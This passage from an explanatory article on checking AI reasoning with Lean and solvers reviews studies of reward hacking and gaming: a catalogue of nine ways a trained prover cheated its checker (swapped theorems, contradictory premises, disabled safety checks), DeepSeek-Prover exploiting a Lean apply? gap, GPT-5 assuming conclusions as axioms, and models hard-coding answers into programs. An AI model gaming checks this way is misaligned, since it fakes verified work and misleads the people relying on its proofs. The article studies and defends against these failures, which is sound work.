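The proof is one line long, the same line that proves the weaker claim. One line is enough because approved loans have passed a review, and loans that pass a review are within the limit. Most everyday arguments are no harder than this once somebody has written out the premises. A proof's length doesn't show whether it is trivial, because a model can take two hundred lines to derive a contradiction between premises 3 and 17.

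Tests that look for easy proofs will therefore flag some good statements. Besides the `VacQ` test, Mei and Douglas check whether a statement can be proved unaided by two of Lean's simplest methods, `rfl`, which proves that two things are equal by computing them, and `simp`, which simplifies. This check exposes many tautologies, but it would also flag 2 + 2 = 4. Mei and Douglas made their checks strict on purpose because they would rather flag a correct statement than miss a wrong one. On 182 correct statements about mathematical functions, their full method, which also uses numerical tests and language model judges, flagged 45%, while GPT-5.5 as the only judge flagged 18%. However, only 5 of the 105 statements that their method accepted were wrong, compared with 28 of the 178 that GPT-5.5 accepted.

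Even the proof `h` can be a good answer. Suppose the policy contains the sentence "no approved loan may exceed the applicant's limit", and a customer asks whether the policy includes this rule. A faithful formalization has that sentence as both its premise and its conclusion, so the Lean file is identical to the one above that assumes its conclusion. The two cases differ only in whether the premise is in the policy, so someone has to check the policy, because no test of the Lean file alone can tell them apart.

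## When do language models write trivial proofs?

The lending examples show that trivial proofs are easy to write, but not how often language models write them. That seems to depend heavily on whether a model is simply asked for a proof or is being trained to write proofs. The models tested so far usually report failure if they are asked for a proof and can't find one. But a model that is rewarded in training each time the checker accepts its file can learn to produce files that pass and support nothing. In one training run, most of the accepted files were of this kind.

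### Asking for proofs that shouldn't exist

Kim and colleagues tested models that had only a prompt to go on. They gave GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 303 English logic problems, 203 from FOLIO and 100 from Multi-LogiEval, a collection of yes-or-no questions that take several steps of deduction. In three of the four conditions, the model wrote the premises, the theorem and the proof in a single pass:

- **Baseline.** The model chooses its own answer. The prompt contains three worked examples, one of which ends in "Uncertain".
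- **Directed.** The prompt specifies the answer to prove. Each problem runs once for True and once for False, and the model may report "Failure", as one of the examples does.
- **Nudged.** This is the directed condition without the example of failure, plus a hint that the problem is hard and that a literal translation of the premises may not be enough.

The hint comes close to encouraging the model to distort the translation. If the premises are consistent, a faithful translation can't allow proofs of both the answers True and False, so the directed and nudged conditions require at least one proof per problem that shouldn't exist.

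The researchers looked for three signs of an unfaithful formalization: a file that compiled but gave a wrong definite answer, proofs of both True and False for the same problem, and a change to the formalization after the model first wrote it. The third sign applies only to the fourth condition, in which the model writes the formalization first and the proof later. Another model, Claude Opus 4.5, then compared the English with the flagged files and with a sample of files that had given right answers.

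Between 87% and 99% of the single-pass files compiled, but a file that declares the premises without proving the conclusion also compiles, so the failure rates are more informative. On FOLIO, 72 of the 203 conclusions are labeled True and 62 False. These counts determine how often a perfect and honest prover would have to report failure, and GPT-5 reported failure at close to those rates.

| GPT-5 on FOLIO | Failures when told to prove True | Failures when told to prove False |
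|---|---|---|
| Perfect, honest prover | 65% | 69% |
| Directed | 66% | 72% |
| Nudged | 62% | 68% |

The hint did have some effect. On the FOLIO problems labeled Uncertain, GPT-5 proved a definite answer in 22 of 414 directed runs and 36 of 414 nudged ones. The judge examined 49 wrong answers from the nudged condition and traced 17 to unfaithful formalizations, compared with 12 of 75 from the other two conditions. The most common fault in those 29 files was an added piece of common knowledge (11 files), while only two files assumed the conclusion.

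Kim and colleagues report no systematic gaming in single-pass generation, which seems fair, but one of their supporting figures is harder to accept. The judge rated the formalization as faithful in 95 of the 124 wrong answers, but a valid proof from faithful premises can't normally reach a wrong answer. So either the label is wrong, the question is ambiguous or contradicts itself, the model's stated answer doesn't match the theorem it proved, or the judge missed something.

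Faulty questions account for some of these cases. One FOLIO problem includes the premise that James works in the lab and another premise that he doesn't. The Multi-LogiEval question "Alex got sunburnt, then was the weather sunny?" could mean "does the sunburn imply sun?" or "did both happen?", and the two readings have different answers. Removing eight faulty problems from FOLIO left only four problems for which a model had proved both True and False. In all four, the model was GPT-5 in the nudged condition.

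The judge also missed real errors. In one FOLIO problem, the conclusion was about a design by Max, but DeepSeek-R1 formalized it as being about a design that Max adores. The judge did not flag the change, although the model's written reasoning mentioned it.

### Fixing the translation before the proof

One safeguard is to settle the formalization before the model starts looking for a proof, so that it can't adjust the premises to suit the proof. In the two-stage condition, the model first wrote the premises and the theorem, with `sorry` in place of the proof. In a second request, it received this file and the original English, with instructions to add the proof and change nothing else. Nothing enforced those instructions, but the researchers could compare the two files to see whether the model had followed them.

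GPT-5 added axioms in 107 of 909 runs. Two of these came from problems with faulty premises or labels, and the judge sorted the other 105:

| What GPT-5 added | Cases |
|---|---|
| The conclusion itself | 59 |
| Common knowledge missing from the premises | 17 |
| An invented fact | 13 |
| An axiom that produced a contradiction | 12 |
| Another fault | 2 |
| Nothing unfaithful | 2 |

GPT-5 seems to add axioms as a last resort. It added them on 88 problems, and on 73 of those it did so in some runs but not in others. On these 73, the runs with an added axiom took 2.06 attempts on average, compared with 1.31 for the runs without one.

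The design of the experiment probably encouraged this. The first stage writes a theorem without knowing whether it is true. For 131 of the 203 FOLIO problems, the conclusion doesn't follow from the premises, so a faithful theorem has no proof. The second prompt nevertheless asks for complete code with a valid proof. It allows the answer "Uncertain", but its only example is a successful proof. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the design may itself cause unfaithful proofs. Their result is therefore a warning about pipelines that require a proof of whatever the first stage wrote, and it doesn't show that separating the stages is a bad idea in general.

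On FOLIO problems labeled Uncertain, GPT-5 gave a wrong definite answer in 90 of 207 two-stage runs, compared with 13 of 207 in the baseline. DeepSeek-R1's wrong definite answers rose from 12 in the baseline to 55, even though it changed the axioms in only two runs across both collections. It had mistranslated premises in the first stage, and comparing the two files can't reveal those mistakes.

### Case 177

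The Olympic medals problem from the previous section, Case 177 in the study, shows the difference between the two models. Its conclusion about the last summer Olympics follows from its premise about Tokyo only with an unstated rule that connects a place with the games held there. These are the two first-stage translations, with the proofs left out:

```lean
-- GPT-5
axiom P3 : WonMostMedalsInLocation US Tokyo
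theorem goal : WonMostMedalsInEvent US LastOlympics

-- DeepSeek-R1
axiom usMedals : wonMostMedals US lastOlympic
theorem goal : wonMostMedals US lastOlympic
```

GPT-5 treated the place and the event as separate, as the English does. (Tokyo has hosted the summer Games twice.) It then couldn't prove the theorem, because nobody had stated the rule connecting them. It added the conclusion itself as an axiom and "proved" the theorem from that. It could instead have added the missing rule as an openly declared assumption, which a reader could have accepted or rejected. Its final answer was still "Uncertain", and its explanation acknowledged that the added axiom wasn't legitimate.

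DeepSeek-R1 wrote in its reasoning that reading the premise as about the event "would make the theorem trivial", and then used that reading. Its answer, "True", matches the label.

Scoring only the answers would mark DeepSeek-R1 right and GPT-5 wrong. The problem in DeepSeek-R1's file is harder to catch than the one in GPT-5's, and the judge also missed it, because the second stage changed nothing and the premise looks like an ordinary translation.

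This limits how reassuring the single-pass results are. A mistranslation that leads to the right answer sets off none of the three signals, and the researchers examined only a sample of right answers. They checked 50 of the judge's decisions by hand and found six missed errors and some false alarms. They tested only two models, both from 2025, and applied no pressure stronger than the nudge. Gaming was rare among the cases the study could detect, but how common it was among the rest is unknown.

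### A gap that a prover found in Lean

Reinforcement learning makes rewarded attempts more likely. If the reward is Lean's acceptance of the file, training favors any file that Lean accepts, including one that exploits a bug in the software. In a prompting experiment, by contrast, success with a trick on one problem doesn't make the model more likely to use it on the next.

DeepSeek-Prover-V2, which DeepSeek trained in this way, produced the best-known case. Lean's `apply?` command searches the library for a fact that would finish the current step. In versions of Lean before 4.20.0, the command could under certain conditions report success while leaving a hidden gap, and Lean didn't print its usual warning about `sorry`. The kernel had not accepted the affected theorems in the ordinary way, so the fault was in the software around the kernel.

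*Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* identifies at least three proofs of this kind among those DeepSeek had claimed. One was for miniF2F, a collection of mostly competition problems, and two were for PutnamBench, which comes from a mathematics contest for US and Canadian undergraduates. The smaller, 7-billion-parameter version of the model wrote both PutnamBench proofs.

Training may not be necessary to find a gap like this. *LeanTree* (Kripner, Šustr and Straka, 2025) reports that its prover, which searches through possible proof steps, produced 12 incorrect proofs of miniF2F problems. A widely used program for running Lean step by step accepted all 12 because it did not send every step to the kernel. Checking each finished proof in Lean itself revealed the errors.

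The three DeepSeek proofs are part of a larger pattern. *Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving* (Bodla and Yang, 2026) tested three prover models on four collections of problems and ran `#print axioms` on every proof that Lean accepted. Many evaluations only search the file for the word `sorry`, which these proofs don't contain, but their axiom lists include `sorryAx`, Lean's mark of an unfinished proof.

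The table shows DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B's results on the 659 PutnamBench problems. With "independent" attempts, the model starts from scratch each time. With "search", a program proposes intermediate steps and allocates more attempts to those that have led to accepted proofs.

| Method | Attempts per problem | Problems apparently solved | Solved after the audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 32 | 13 | 9 |
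| Independent | 128 | 18 | 10 |
| Search | 32 | 27 | 16 |
| Search | 128 | 44 | 25 |

Going from 32 to 128 independent attempts seemed to solve five more problems, but only one of the five held up in the audit. The search gives a reward for unfinished proofs that Lean accepts, so it could have steered toward them. But at 128 attempts, the audit removed about the same share of apparent solutions with search (43%) as without it (44%), and Bodla and Yang don't blame the search. The numbers are small and come from single runs.

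The proof in one of the rejected files has the usual base case, inductive step and closing lines of a proof by induction. The middle of the inductive step contains a chain of fallback commands, each of which runs only if the earlier ones fail, and `apply?` is among the last. When the researchers removed `apply?`, the file no longer compiled. A reader skimming the proof would probably have thought it was complete.

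The audit found the fault still present in Lean 4.15.0, which was released well after the version in which DeepSeek first documented the behavior. It found no such proofs from the other two models, Goedel-Prover-V2-8B and Kimina-Prover-7B, whose developers also trained them with feedback from Lean. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* warns that provers trained by reinforcement learning will exploit any loophole that raises their reward, which is too strong as a prediction about every prover but may be the right assumption when designing the reward. The audit checks only for unfinished proofs and added axioms, so a file can pass it while proving something other than the original problem.

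### Nine ways to cheat a reward

The DeepSeek results don't compare the model before and after it began to use the gap, but *LongCat-Flash-Prover* describes such a change during training. The Chinese company Meituan was training a 560-billion-parameter model to write Lean proofs. Around the 80th step of reinforcement learning, the share of training problems with an accepted proof jumped.

The team traced the jump to its own checking program. The program confirmed that Lean accepted the file and that the wording of the target theorem was unchanged, but the model could write whatever it liked around the theorem. A prover needs some of that freedom, because long proofs depend on helper lemmas. The team found nine kinds of cheating in the model's files:

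| What the model does | Why the file can pass |
|---|---|
| Swaps the theorem for an easy one with the same name | Lean checks the easy one |
| Ends the file early | Lean never reads the theorem |
| Adds an unproved assumption | The proof simply cites it |
| Declares a contradictory premise outside the theorem | Everything follows from it |
| Redefines a concept that the theorem uses | The same words state something easy |
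| Changes an earlier definition that the problem relies on | The difficulty disappears |
| Gives a symbol such as "divides" a new meaning | The relation always holds |
| Alters Lean's own syntax or commands | Lean skips or hides the error |
| Turns off a safety check | A circular argument passes |

Most of these methods have the same flaws as the loan examples, but the flaws are harder to spot. They assume the conclusion, rely on a contradiction, or use a definition that is always true. Ending the file early, altering Lean's commands and turning off safety checks go further and interfere with the check itself.

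The team added the structural check described in the previous section, so that forbidden changes no longer earned a reward. They restarted training from step 80 and compared the resulting model with the one that had continued under the old reward. Each model attempted 1,024 training problems.

| Files that pass | Old reward (step 100) | Repaired reward (step 96) |
|---|---|---|
| Lean accepts the file | 1,003 | 715 |
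| The theorem is also unchanged | 999 | 702 |
| The file also passes the new check | 286 | 499 |

By the old standard, the model trained with the faulty reward solved nearly 98% of the problems, far more than the model trained with the repaired reward. It had actually solved 28%, while the other model solved 49%. The faulty reward inflated the first model's score and also led the model to prove fewer problems, presumably because cheating was easier than proving.

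The repair didn't remove the behavior completely. Of the 702 files from the second model that passed the old checks, 203 (29%) failed the new check. Some of these failures may come from behavior the model learned before step 80 that 16 more steps didn't remove, though a strict check might also reject a few harmless additions.

For its hardest problems, the team also tells the model in the prompt to declare a statement unprovable when it can't be proved, and never to introduce a false lemma to get a contradiction. Kim and colleagues' directed condition offered a similar option, and the models used it often. Neither study tested the effect of this option alone, because the nudged condition removed the example of failure and added the hint at the same time.

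The structural check needs an existing formal theorem, so it doesn't work when the LongCat model learns to translate English problems into Lean. The team tests these translations with Lean's syntax check and two other language models, which vote on whether each translation is faithful. A model trained this way could, in principle, learn to write unfaithful translations that the two models tend to approve, as Claude wrongly approved DeepSeek-R1's premise about the medals.

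### Writing the answer into the program

Models that write programs for a solver can also take a shortcut, by writing a program that just prints an answer they have already worked out. To find such programs, Amonkar and colleagues examined the reasoning that the models in their scheduling study wrote before each program. They counted a paragraph as "solver-like" if it assigned, tested or ruled out values for the unknowns in the problem, such as the time of a meeting. Planning how to encode the problem didn't count. A language model labeled every paragraph, and it agreed with a human on 103 of 110. Another prompt had a language model compare each program with the reasoning to identify which decisions the program had copied.

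Solver-like passages appeared in 85% of 2,000 attempts and took up 24% of the reasoning text, although the prompt had told the models to leave the solving to the program. Most of this work was redundant, since the program usually computed the answer again. Copying was less common among the 1,791 programs that ran:

| How the program used the earlier answer | Programs |
|---|---|
| Printed it without computing anything | 47 |
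| Fixed some of its decisions and computed the rest | 88 |
| Searched in an order that led to that answer | 28 |

Fixing some decisions in advance can be harmless, or even necessary when the formal language can't express a constraint. Printing the whole answer is closer to assuming the conclusion. Where the researchers could check the answer in the reasoning, 26 printed answers were right and 19 were wrong. A test that looks only at the output passes all 26, although these programs support the answer no more than if the model had simply stated it.

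The behavior also depended heavily on the model and the task. GPT-OSS-120B wrote 40 of the 47 programs, all 40 for planning a day of meetings in ordinary Python. A warning against this in the prompt reduced the 40 to zero with one wording and to one with another. But with the first wording, the number of programs that hard-coded only part of the answer rose from 11 to 15, so some of the copying may have become less visible. The placeholders described earlier worked better than either warning. The study covers only models whose full reasoning is visible, which excludes GPT-5, Claude and Gemini.

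### What the word "gaming" claims

Kim and colleagues count an unfaithful formalization as gaming if it makes possible a proof that a faithful one would not have allowed, whatever the model was "trying" to do. An accidentally reversed "if" is thus gaming when it makes the proof possible, but an ordinary mistake when it blocks it. The study's finding of no systematic gaming is therefore compatible with dozens of individual cases.

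The definition of gaming requires a comparison with a faithful formalization. This is easy when the right answer is Uncertain, because then no faithful formalization proves True or False. Case 177 is harder because the conclusion cannot be proved from a literal translation of the premises, but can be proved if the translation includes the rule about places and events. Whether DeepSeek-R1's shortcut was gaming depends on whether a faithful translation may include that rule.

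A definition based on intent would need evidence that the model used the shortcut to get an unsupported proof accepted. The closest evidence in the experiment is DeepSeek-R1's remark about the theorem becoming trivial, but it is weak because written reasoning often misrepresents how a model arrived at its answer, according to several studies that Amonkar and colleagues cite. In the same case, GPT-5 assumed the conclusion and then declined to claim that it followed, which is evidence against an intent to deceive.

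The LongCat run supports a claim between these two, that the reward made cheating more frequent. The pass rate and the audited files show this without any need to attribute intent to the model. The claim also goes beyond the outcome-based definition because it gives a reason to expect further tricks. When someone repairs a checker, training will favor any new trick that still earns the reward, whereas accidental mistranslations have no particular tendency to move to the next weak point. A team that trains a prover therefore has to inspect its accepted proofs again after every repair. A team that only prompts one would probably make better use of its time by comparing the premises with the English.

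## Does the formal statement mean what the English says?

Fermat's Last Theorem is the claim that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ if n is 3 or more. In Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a blog post on how to read such claims, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard gives a Lean version that looks right at first glance. Slightly rearranged, it is:

```lean
def Fermat : Prop :=
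  ∀ n : ℕ, 3 ≤ n → ∀ a b c : ℕ, a ^ n + b ^ n ≠ c ^ n
```

In Lean, the natural numbers (`ℕ`) include 0. If a, b and c are all 0 and n is 3, both sides of the equation are 0, so the statement is false. Lean still compiles it, because a false statement can be grammatical. Requiring a and b to be greater than 0 fixes the statement.

This statement is wrong by one condition, though it makes a definite claim about the right subject and is neither a tautology nor vacuous. An error that weakens a statement does more damage than one that makes it false. No prover can prove a false statement, so that error usually comes to light, but an easy proof of a weakened statement looks like a proof of the harder claim. According to *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, this happened with Problem 124 from a database of questions by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The AI system Aristotle solved a Lean version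 that was weaker than Erdős had intended, and nobody noticed until it had found an easy proof.

An expert can read Buzzard's two lines in seconds. Other statements take far longer, because Mathlib, Lean's main mathematics library, lacks the concepts they need. Buzzard mentions a Lean statement of the Hodge conjecture, an open problem in geometry, that relies on more than 10,000 lines of code beyond Mathlib. A mistake in any definition the statement uses could change what the statement means.

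### Lean's arithmetic

Lean's arithmetic operations return a value even where ordinary arithmetic has none, and on natural numbers they return only natural numbers.

| Expression | Ordinary arithmetic | Lean |
|---|---|---|
| 2 / 0 | undefined | 0 |
| 2 − 3, with natural numbers | −1 | 0 |
| 7 / 2, with natural numbers | 3.5 | 3 |
| √−1, with real numbers | no real value | 0 |

These conventions are consistent, and people who know them add the missing conditions to their theorems. A translator who forgets them can write something quite different from the English. Suppose a bank claims that no withdrawal takes an account below zero, and a model writes the amounts as natural numbers:

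```lean
theorem never_overdrawn (balance withdrawal : Nat) :
    0 ≤ balance - withdrawal :=
  Nat.zero_le _
```

Lean accepts this. If the balance is $20 and the withdrawal is $50, Lean computes 20 − 50 as 0, which isn't below zero, so the theorem would hold even for a bank that allowed any overdraft. With `Int`, Lean's type for integers, the same statement would be false.

The conventions can also turn a true claim into a false one. Subtracting b from a and then adding it back should give a, but with natural numbers a = 2 and b = 3, Lean gives 3. Because of the division convention, x = 0 solves 1/x = 0 in Lean, although the equation has no solution in ordinary arithmetic. A model could therefore give x = 0 as the answer and have a valid proof.

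### Direction and scope in everyday sentences

Small words cause similar errors in claims without arithmetic. "Only contractors have badges" means that everyone with a badge is a contractor. If a model overlooks "only", it writes the converse, that every contractor has a badge.

"Every contractor reports to a manager" has two possible formulas. In Lean, `∃` means "there is" and `∧` means "and":

```lean
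∀ x, Contractor x → ∃ y, Manager y ∧ ReportsTo x y
∃ y, Manager y ∧ ∀ x, Contractor x → ReportsTo x y
```

The first allows each contractor a different manager, while the second requires one manager for all of them. If Ana and Ben are both contractors, only the second implies that they share a manager. Most people would read the sentence the first way, but English permits both. *FOL-Proof* (Clark and Katz, 2026) cites audits of formalization data in which up to 48% of the sentences had more than one legitimate reading. Comparing each translation with a single reference formula will therefore mark some faithful translations as wrong.

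### Faults in published test sets

Mistranslations also affect the problem sets that developers use to compare provers. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* audited five of these sets: miniF2F, ProofNet, FormalMath, CombiBench and ProverBench. Several exist in competing versions, so the audit covered 13 variants with 10,318 problems, many of them duplicates.

The researchers wrote programs that search each Lean statement for risky patterns, such as a division. When a program finds one, it tries to prove that the risk can't arise, for example that the divisor is never zero, and issues a warning if it fails. Other programs look for numbers that refute the statement or for premises that contradict each other.

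The audit produced 4,833 warnings, including 1,518 for possible division by zero, 796 for subtraction on natural numbers, 540 for functions such as the square root used outside their usual range, and 538 for whole-number division. For 398 of the findings, the programs had a machine-checkable proof of the fault. The table shows one or two variants of each collection.

| Collection | Problems | Warnings | Proven faults |
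|---|---|---|---|
| FormalMath | 5,560 | 3,250 | 141 |
| ProverBench | 325 | 370 | 208 |
| ProofNet, original | 371 | 82 | 5 |
| ProofNet, corrected | 371 | 67 | 1 |
| miniF2F, a Lean 4 version | 488 | 135 | 6 |
| CombiBench | 100 | 78 | 1 |

None of these figures is an error rate. Many warnings are false alarms, and a language model that read the surrounding code dismissed about a third of ProverBench's. The count of proven faults leaves out every fault that a program can't prove. ProverBench's high count comes almost entirely from 199 uses of an axiom, which can let a prover cite the problem as its own solution. FormalMath's 141 proven faults, about one for every 40 problems, are probably a better guide to ordinary mistakes.

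Other faults can be found only by reading the statements. One Lean statement contains an inequality but omits the second half of the problem, which asks when the two sides are equal. A ProverBench problem gives the solutions of an equation with two variables swapped, so the English is false and a faithful formalization would be too. Some omissions are harmless. One ProofNet statement leaves out the condition that a vector space has finite dimension. The paper says the theorem needs this condition, but Lean's ordinary logic includes the axiom of choice, which is enough to prove the theorem in any dimension.

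To measure the effect on scores, the researchers corrected 20 unprovable problems by hand. DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B and Kimina-Prover-8B had solved none of the originals, but solved three and two of the corrected versions, respectively. Unprovable problems lower a prover's score, while weakened ones raise it. The provers' pass rates on ProofNet fell when the researchers used the version with repaired statements. The two effects can partly cancel, so a published score may look plausible even if many of the benchmark's problems are faulty.

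### How often models mistranslate

In *Beyond Compilation*, Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues (2026) asked language models to translate 227 statements from four university textbooks into Lean, without proofs. They accepted a translation if it compiled and two other language models, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, each rated its faithfulness at least 9 out of 10.

Their best system was GPT-5.2 with a search tool and Lean's error messages. Of its 198 translations that compiled, the judges accepted 131. Three people reviewed the other 67, and the majority found that 54 were mistranslations. So at least 27% of the translations that compiled were wrong. The error messages raised the compile rate more than any other tool, but nearly half of the extra translations that compiled failed the check for meaning. The model had often changed the claim to make it compile. *Theory-Scale Auto-Formalization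 of Logic for Computer Science* (2026) describes a large Lean project with a rule against this. The project counts a faithful statement as progress even without a proof, and removes an unfaithful statement even if it has been proved.

Newer models do much better. With no tools for the translator and GPT-5.2 as the only judge, GPT-5.2 accepted 83% of the translations from each of GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, compared with 21% of its own. A review of the two newer models' 54 rejected translations found only four real errors, and most of the rest were mistakes by the judge. But the reviewers were also language models, and one of them, Claude Opus 5.5, was reviewing some of its own translations. Textbook statements also leave less to interpretation than ordinary questions or company policies do.

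### Translating the formula back

One way to test a formula is to translate it back into English. Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett (2026), in *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*, then translate that English into a second formula, so that a solver can compare the two. A model writes the first formula from the original sentence. A separate call, without access to that sentence, turns the formula into English, and a third call turns the English into the second formula. Z3 tests whether the two formulas are equivalent. If they aren't, a language model looks for the earliest step that changed the meaning, and the system redoes the process from that step.

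The experiment used Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2 on 150 traffic rules and 77 hunting and fishing rules from Texas law. As a separate check, a smaller language model compared each rule with its back-translation. It found signs of changed meaning 1.4 to 2.5 times as often among rules that failed the Z3 test as among rules that passed.

The test misses any error in the first translation if the second and third are perfect, because the two formulas will then agree. Suppose the rule is that no vehicle may pass a stopped school bus, and the first formula mentions only cars. A correct back-translation is "no car may pass a stopped school bus", and a correct formula for that sentence is equivalent to the first one. The formulas agree, although neither covers trucks. Amrollahi and colleagues therefore treat agreement as evidence, not as a guarantee, that the first formula is correct.

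Results from small models fit this explanation. Clark and Katz ran a similar round trip on simple sentences from ProofWriter. It accepted 90% of the correct formulas, but also 78% of those with a deliberate error. On longer sentences, which the models translated badly, it accepted about 1% of each kind.

Translating the formal statement back into English and comparing it with the original would reveal the missing trucks. In *EconCSLib* (2026), a project to formalize research in economics and computation, a model translates each Lean statement back into English without seeing the paper it came from. A person can then compare the translation with the original. The project still reports that its most common problem is errors in matching statements to papers.

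### Comparing several translations

A system can also translate the same sentence several times and test whether the formulas agree, as VERGE does with three translations. Agreement is some evidence of a stable reading, and disagreement may reveal a fault in the sentence itself. *Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements* (2026) reports that repeatedly formalizing requirements for medical devices exposes hidden ambiguity. *NeuroSTAR* (2026) uses differences between several models' formulas to guide revision. It reports so many ambiguities and inconsistencies in existing test sets that its developers removed 48% of the data.

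Repetition corrects occasional slips but not a misreading that the model makes every time.

Two faithful translations can also fail to match each other because they use different names or definitions. Zhang and colleagues took 183 pairs of accepted Lean translations, with both versions in each pair stating the same textbook claim. Their automated search proved only 113 pairs (62%) equivalent. The others may well be equivalent too, but a system that required a proof of equivalence would have rejected them.

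### Testing formulas on concrete cases

People often understand an example more reliably than a general rule. Semantic Self-Verification, the method in *Instantiation-based Formalization of Logical Reasoning Tasks using Language Models and Logical Solvers*, uses examples to test each formula. One law school question, about technicians who repair radios, televisions and VCRs, includes the rule that Stacy doesn't repair any type of machine that Yolanda repairs.

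Suppose a model mistranslates this as "there is a type of machine that Stacy and Yolanda don't both repair". The system also has the model write two concrete cases, one that the rule allows and one that it forbids:

| Case | Correct result | Result with the wrong formula |
|---|---|---|
| Stacy repairs radios and Yolanda repairs televisions | `sat` | `sat` |
| Both repair televisions | `unsat` | `sat` |

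Z3 combines each case with the formula. The second case exposes the mistake, because the wrong formula lets both women repair televisions as long as there is some other type they don't both repair. The system sends the failed case back to the model, which might then replace "there is" with "for every".

The next table gives the results with GPT-4. The accuracy column includes answers that failed the check, which the system returns with a warning.

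| Test | Coverage of verified answers | Precision of verified answers | Accuracy of all answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| AR-LSAT | 21.7% | 94.0% | 71.3% |
| FOLIO | 25.0% | 98.0% | 80.9% |
| LogicalDeduction | 43.7% | 100% | 89.7% |
| ProntoQA | 66.0% | 100% | 100% |
| ProofWriter | 75.2% | 98.7% | 98.0% |

The researchers attribute every verified answer marked wrong to a mistake in the test's answer key, which would make precision 100% throughout. On AR-LSAT, that figure is based on only 50 verified answers, and 50 answers without an error are still compatible with a true error rate of almost 6%.

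Five of GPT-3.5's wrong answers passed. In two cases, the examples covered too little. In one of these, the formalization merged "Gary is nice" and "Gary is kind" into a single property, and no example described someone who was nice but not kind. In a third case, the model translated "Fiona is quiet" as "Fiona is not quiet" in both the formula and the example, so the two agreed. The other two formalizations contained extra constraints. The method can also miss omitted constraints, because the system takes its examples from the constraints in the program and writes none for a rule that the model left out.

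### Language models as judges

A language model can also judge whether a formula matches the English, as Claude did in Kim and colleagues' study. *FaithSieve* (2026) has its judge give separate scores for whether a Lean statement preserves the direction of an implication, the order of quantifiers, negations, and the roles of assumptions and conclusions.

On a sample of 59 translations by Aristotle, the two judges in *Beyond Compilation* agreed with the majority of three human reviewers in 54 cases. The majority agreed with 44 of the judges' 46 acceptances but only 10 of their 13 rejections. The reviewers didn't always agree with each other either. Depending on the pair, two reviewers gave the same verdict on between 76% and 91% of cases.

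Language model judges that search for a particular kind of error raise many false alarms. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* tested GPT-5.2 on 92 problems, asking about six kinds of error for each. The model found 91% of the known errors, but about three in four of its alarms were false.

*Beyond Solver Verdicts* instead trains a judge. Singh and colleagues used Z3 to compare thousands of formalizations with reference versions, then trained a 27-billion-parameter model to predict the result from the problem and the candidate formula alone. The training data included 732 formulas that each had one deliberate error, such as a reversed comparison, that left Z3's verdict unchanged. The researchers measured how often the judge scores a randomly chosen equivalent formula above a non-equivalent one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect judge scores 1.

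| Method | Score |
|---|---|
| Trained judge | 0.961 |
| Vote among five translations | 0.863 |
| Z3's verdict alone | 0.500 |

On a different set, the translation round trip scored 0.578 and a version of the trained judge scored 0.950. On problems from other collections, the trained judge's scores ranged from 0.642 to 0.964.

A formal statement can match the reference without quite matching the English. On a set of disputed cases, the researchers also scored judges against the majority opinion of several language models on what each text meant. The trained judge scored 0.679 and an ordinary judge 0.778. The trained judge may have learned how the reference authors write formulas as well as what the sentences mean. It also had only a modest effect on answers. The full system raised accuracy from 65.5% to 76.8%, but a simple vote among five attempts accounted for 9.3 of the 11.3 points.

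All these judges can make the same mistakes as the translator, because a judge compares the formula with its own reading of the sentence. If the translator takes "only contractors have badges" to mean that contractors have badges, and the judge reads it the same way, the judge will approve the wrong formula. This may be why Claude approved DeepSeek-R1's premise about the Olympic medals.

A second judge helps only if it makes different mistakes from the first. Suppose two judges each approve 10% of wrong formulas. If their errors are independent, only 1% will get past both, but if they misread the same sentences, 10% will. In *Beyond Compilation*, Gemini accepted 1,309 of the 1,326 translations that GPT-5.2 had accepted, so the second judge removed only 17. Most of the translations both accepted were probably right, but Zhang and colleagues warn against treating such agreement as independent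 confirmation, because different language models' errors are correlated.

For the same reason, the system for formalizing textbooks and papers described in *M2F* (2026) uses models to help with sorting but relies on a human expert to approve each statement. Meta instead had AI systems do most of the checking for meaning in its library based on 26 mathematics textbooks. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (2026), a paper prompted by the dispute over OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof, quotes a critic who says that none of the library's statements from one of the books are accurate.

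### Readings from a grammar

FOL-Proof avoids shared misreadings by using a grammar instead of a second language model. The English Resource Grammar is a large set of rules that linguists wrote by hand. From its analysis of "every contractor reports to a manager", a program derives two readings, one in which all contractors report to the same manager and one in which they may report to different managers. Fixed rules turn each reading into a formula, and Z3 tests whether the language model's formula is equivalent to any of these formulas.

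FOL-Proof certifies the formula if one reading matches. It rejects the formula if it has checked every reading it can handle and none matches. It abstains if the search is incomplete or the sentence contains a construction it doesn't support.

Clark and Katz tested it on 2,000 pairs of long sentences and formulas, half of them with one deliberate error:

| Method | Correct formulas accepted | Wrong formulas rejected |
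|---|---|---|
| FOL-Proof | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5-7B as judge | 98.8% | 49.9% |
| Vote among three small models | 99.9% | 26.8% |

The other judges were small models, so this doesn't show that FOL-Proof would beat a frontier model. The sentences also favored FOL-Proof, because the researchers generated them for the test and, with a language model's help, prepared special rules for the names and phrasing in each collection. FOL-Proof accepted 78% of the correct formulas from ProofWriter and abstained on the rest.

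The more premises a question has, the more likely FOL-Proof is to abstain on at least one. Clark and Katz also used FOL-Proof as a filter that let a question through only if every sentence had a certified translation. All the answers were right, but the system answered only 25.5% of questions in ProofWriter, 56.7% in ProntoQA and 70.2% in RuleTaker, a similar collection.

FOL-Proof's main weakness is that it accepts readings that the grammar permits but nobody intends. "Some cats are not black" normally means that at least one cat isn't black. FOL-Proof also certified formulas of the form "no cats are black", because its analysis allows "not" to apply to the whole sentence. The method doesn't recognize synonyms, and its logic has no arithmetic, so it couldn't check the claim about loans and limits. It is a strong test for short, regular sentences, such as simple eligibility rules, but of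 little use for a contract.

### From the verdict back to English

Even when the formalization is faithful and the proof is valid, the reply can still be inaccurate, because a language model usually writes the final text. Suppose Lean has proved the weaker claim from the bank example, that no approved loan exceeds $50,000. The model might then tell the customer, without any checker having examined the sentence, that the policy prevents anyone from borrowing more than they can afford.

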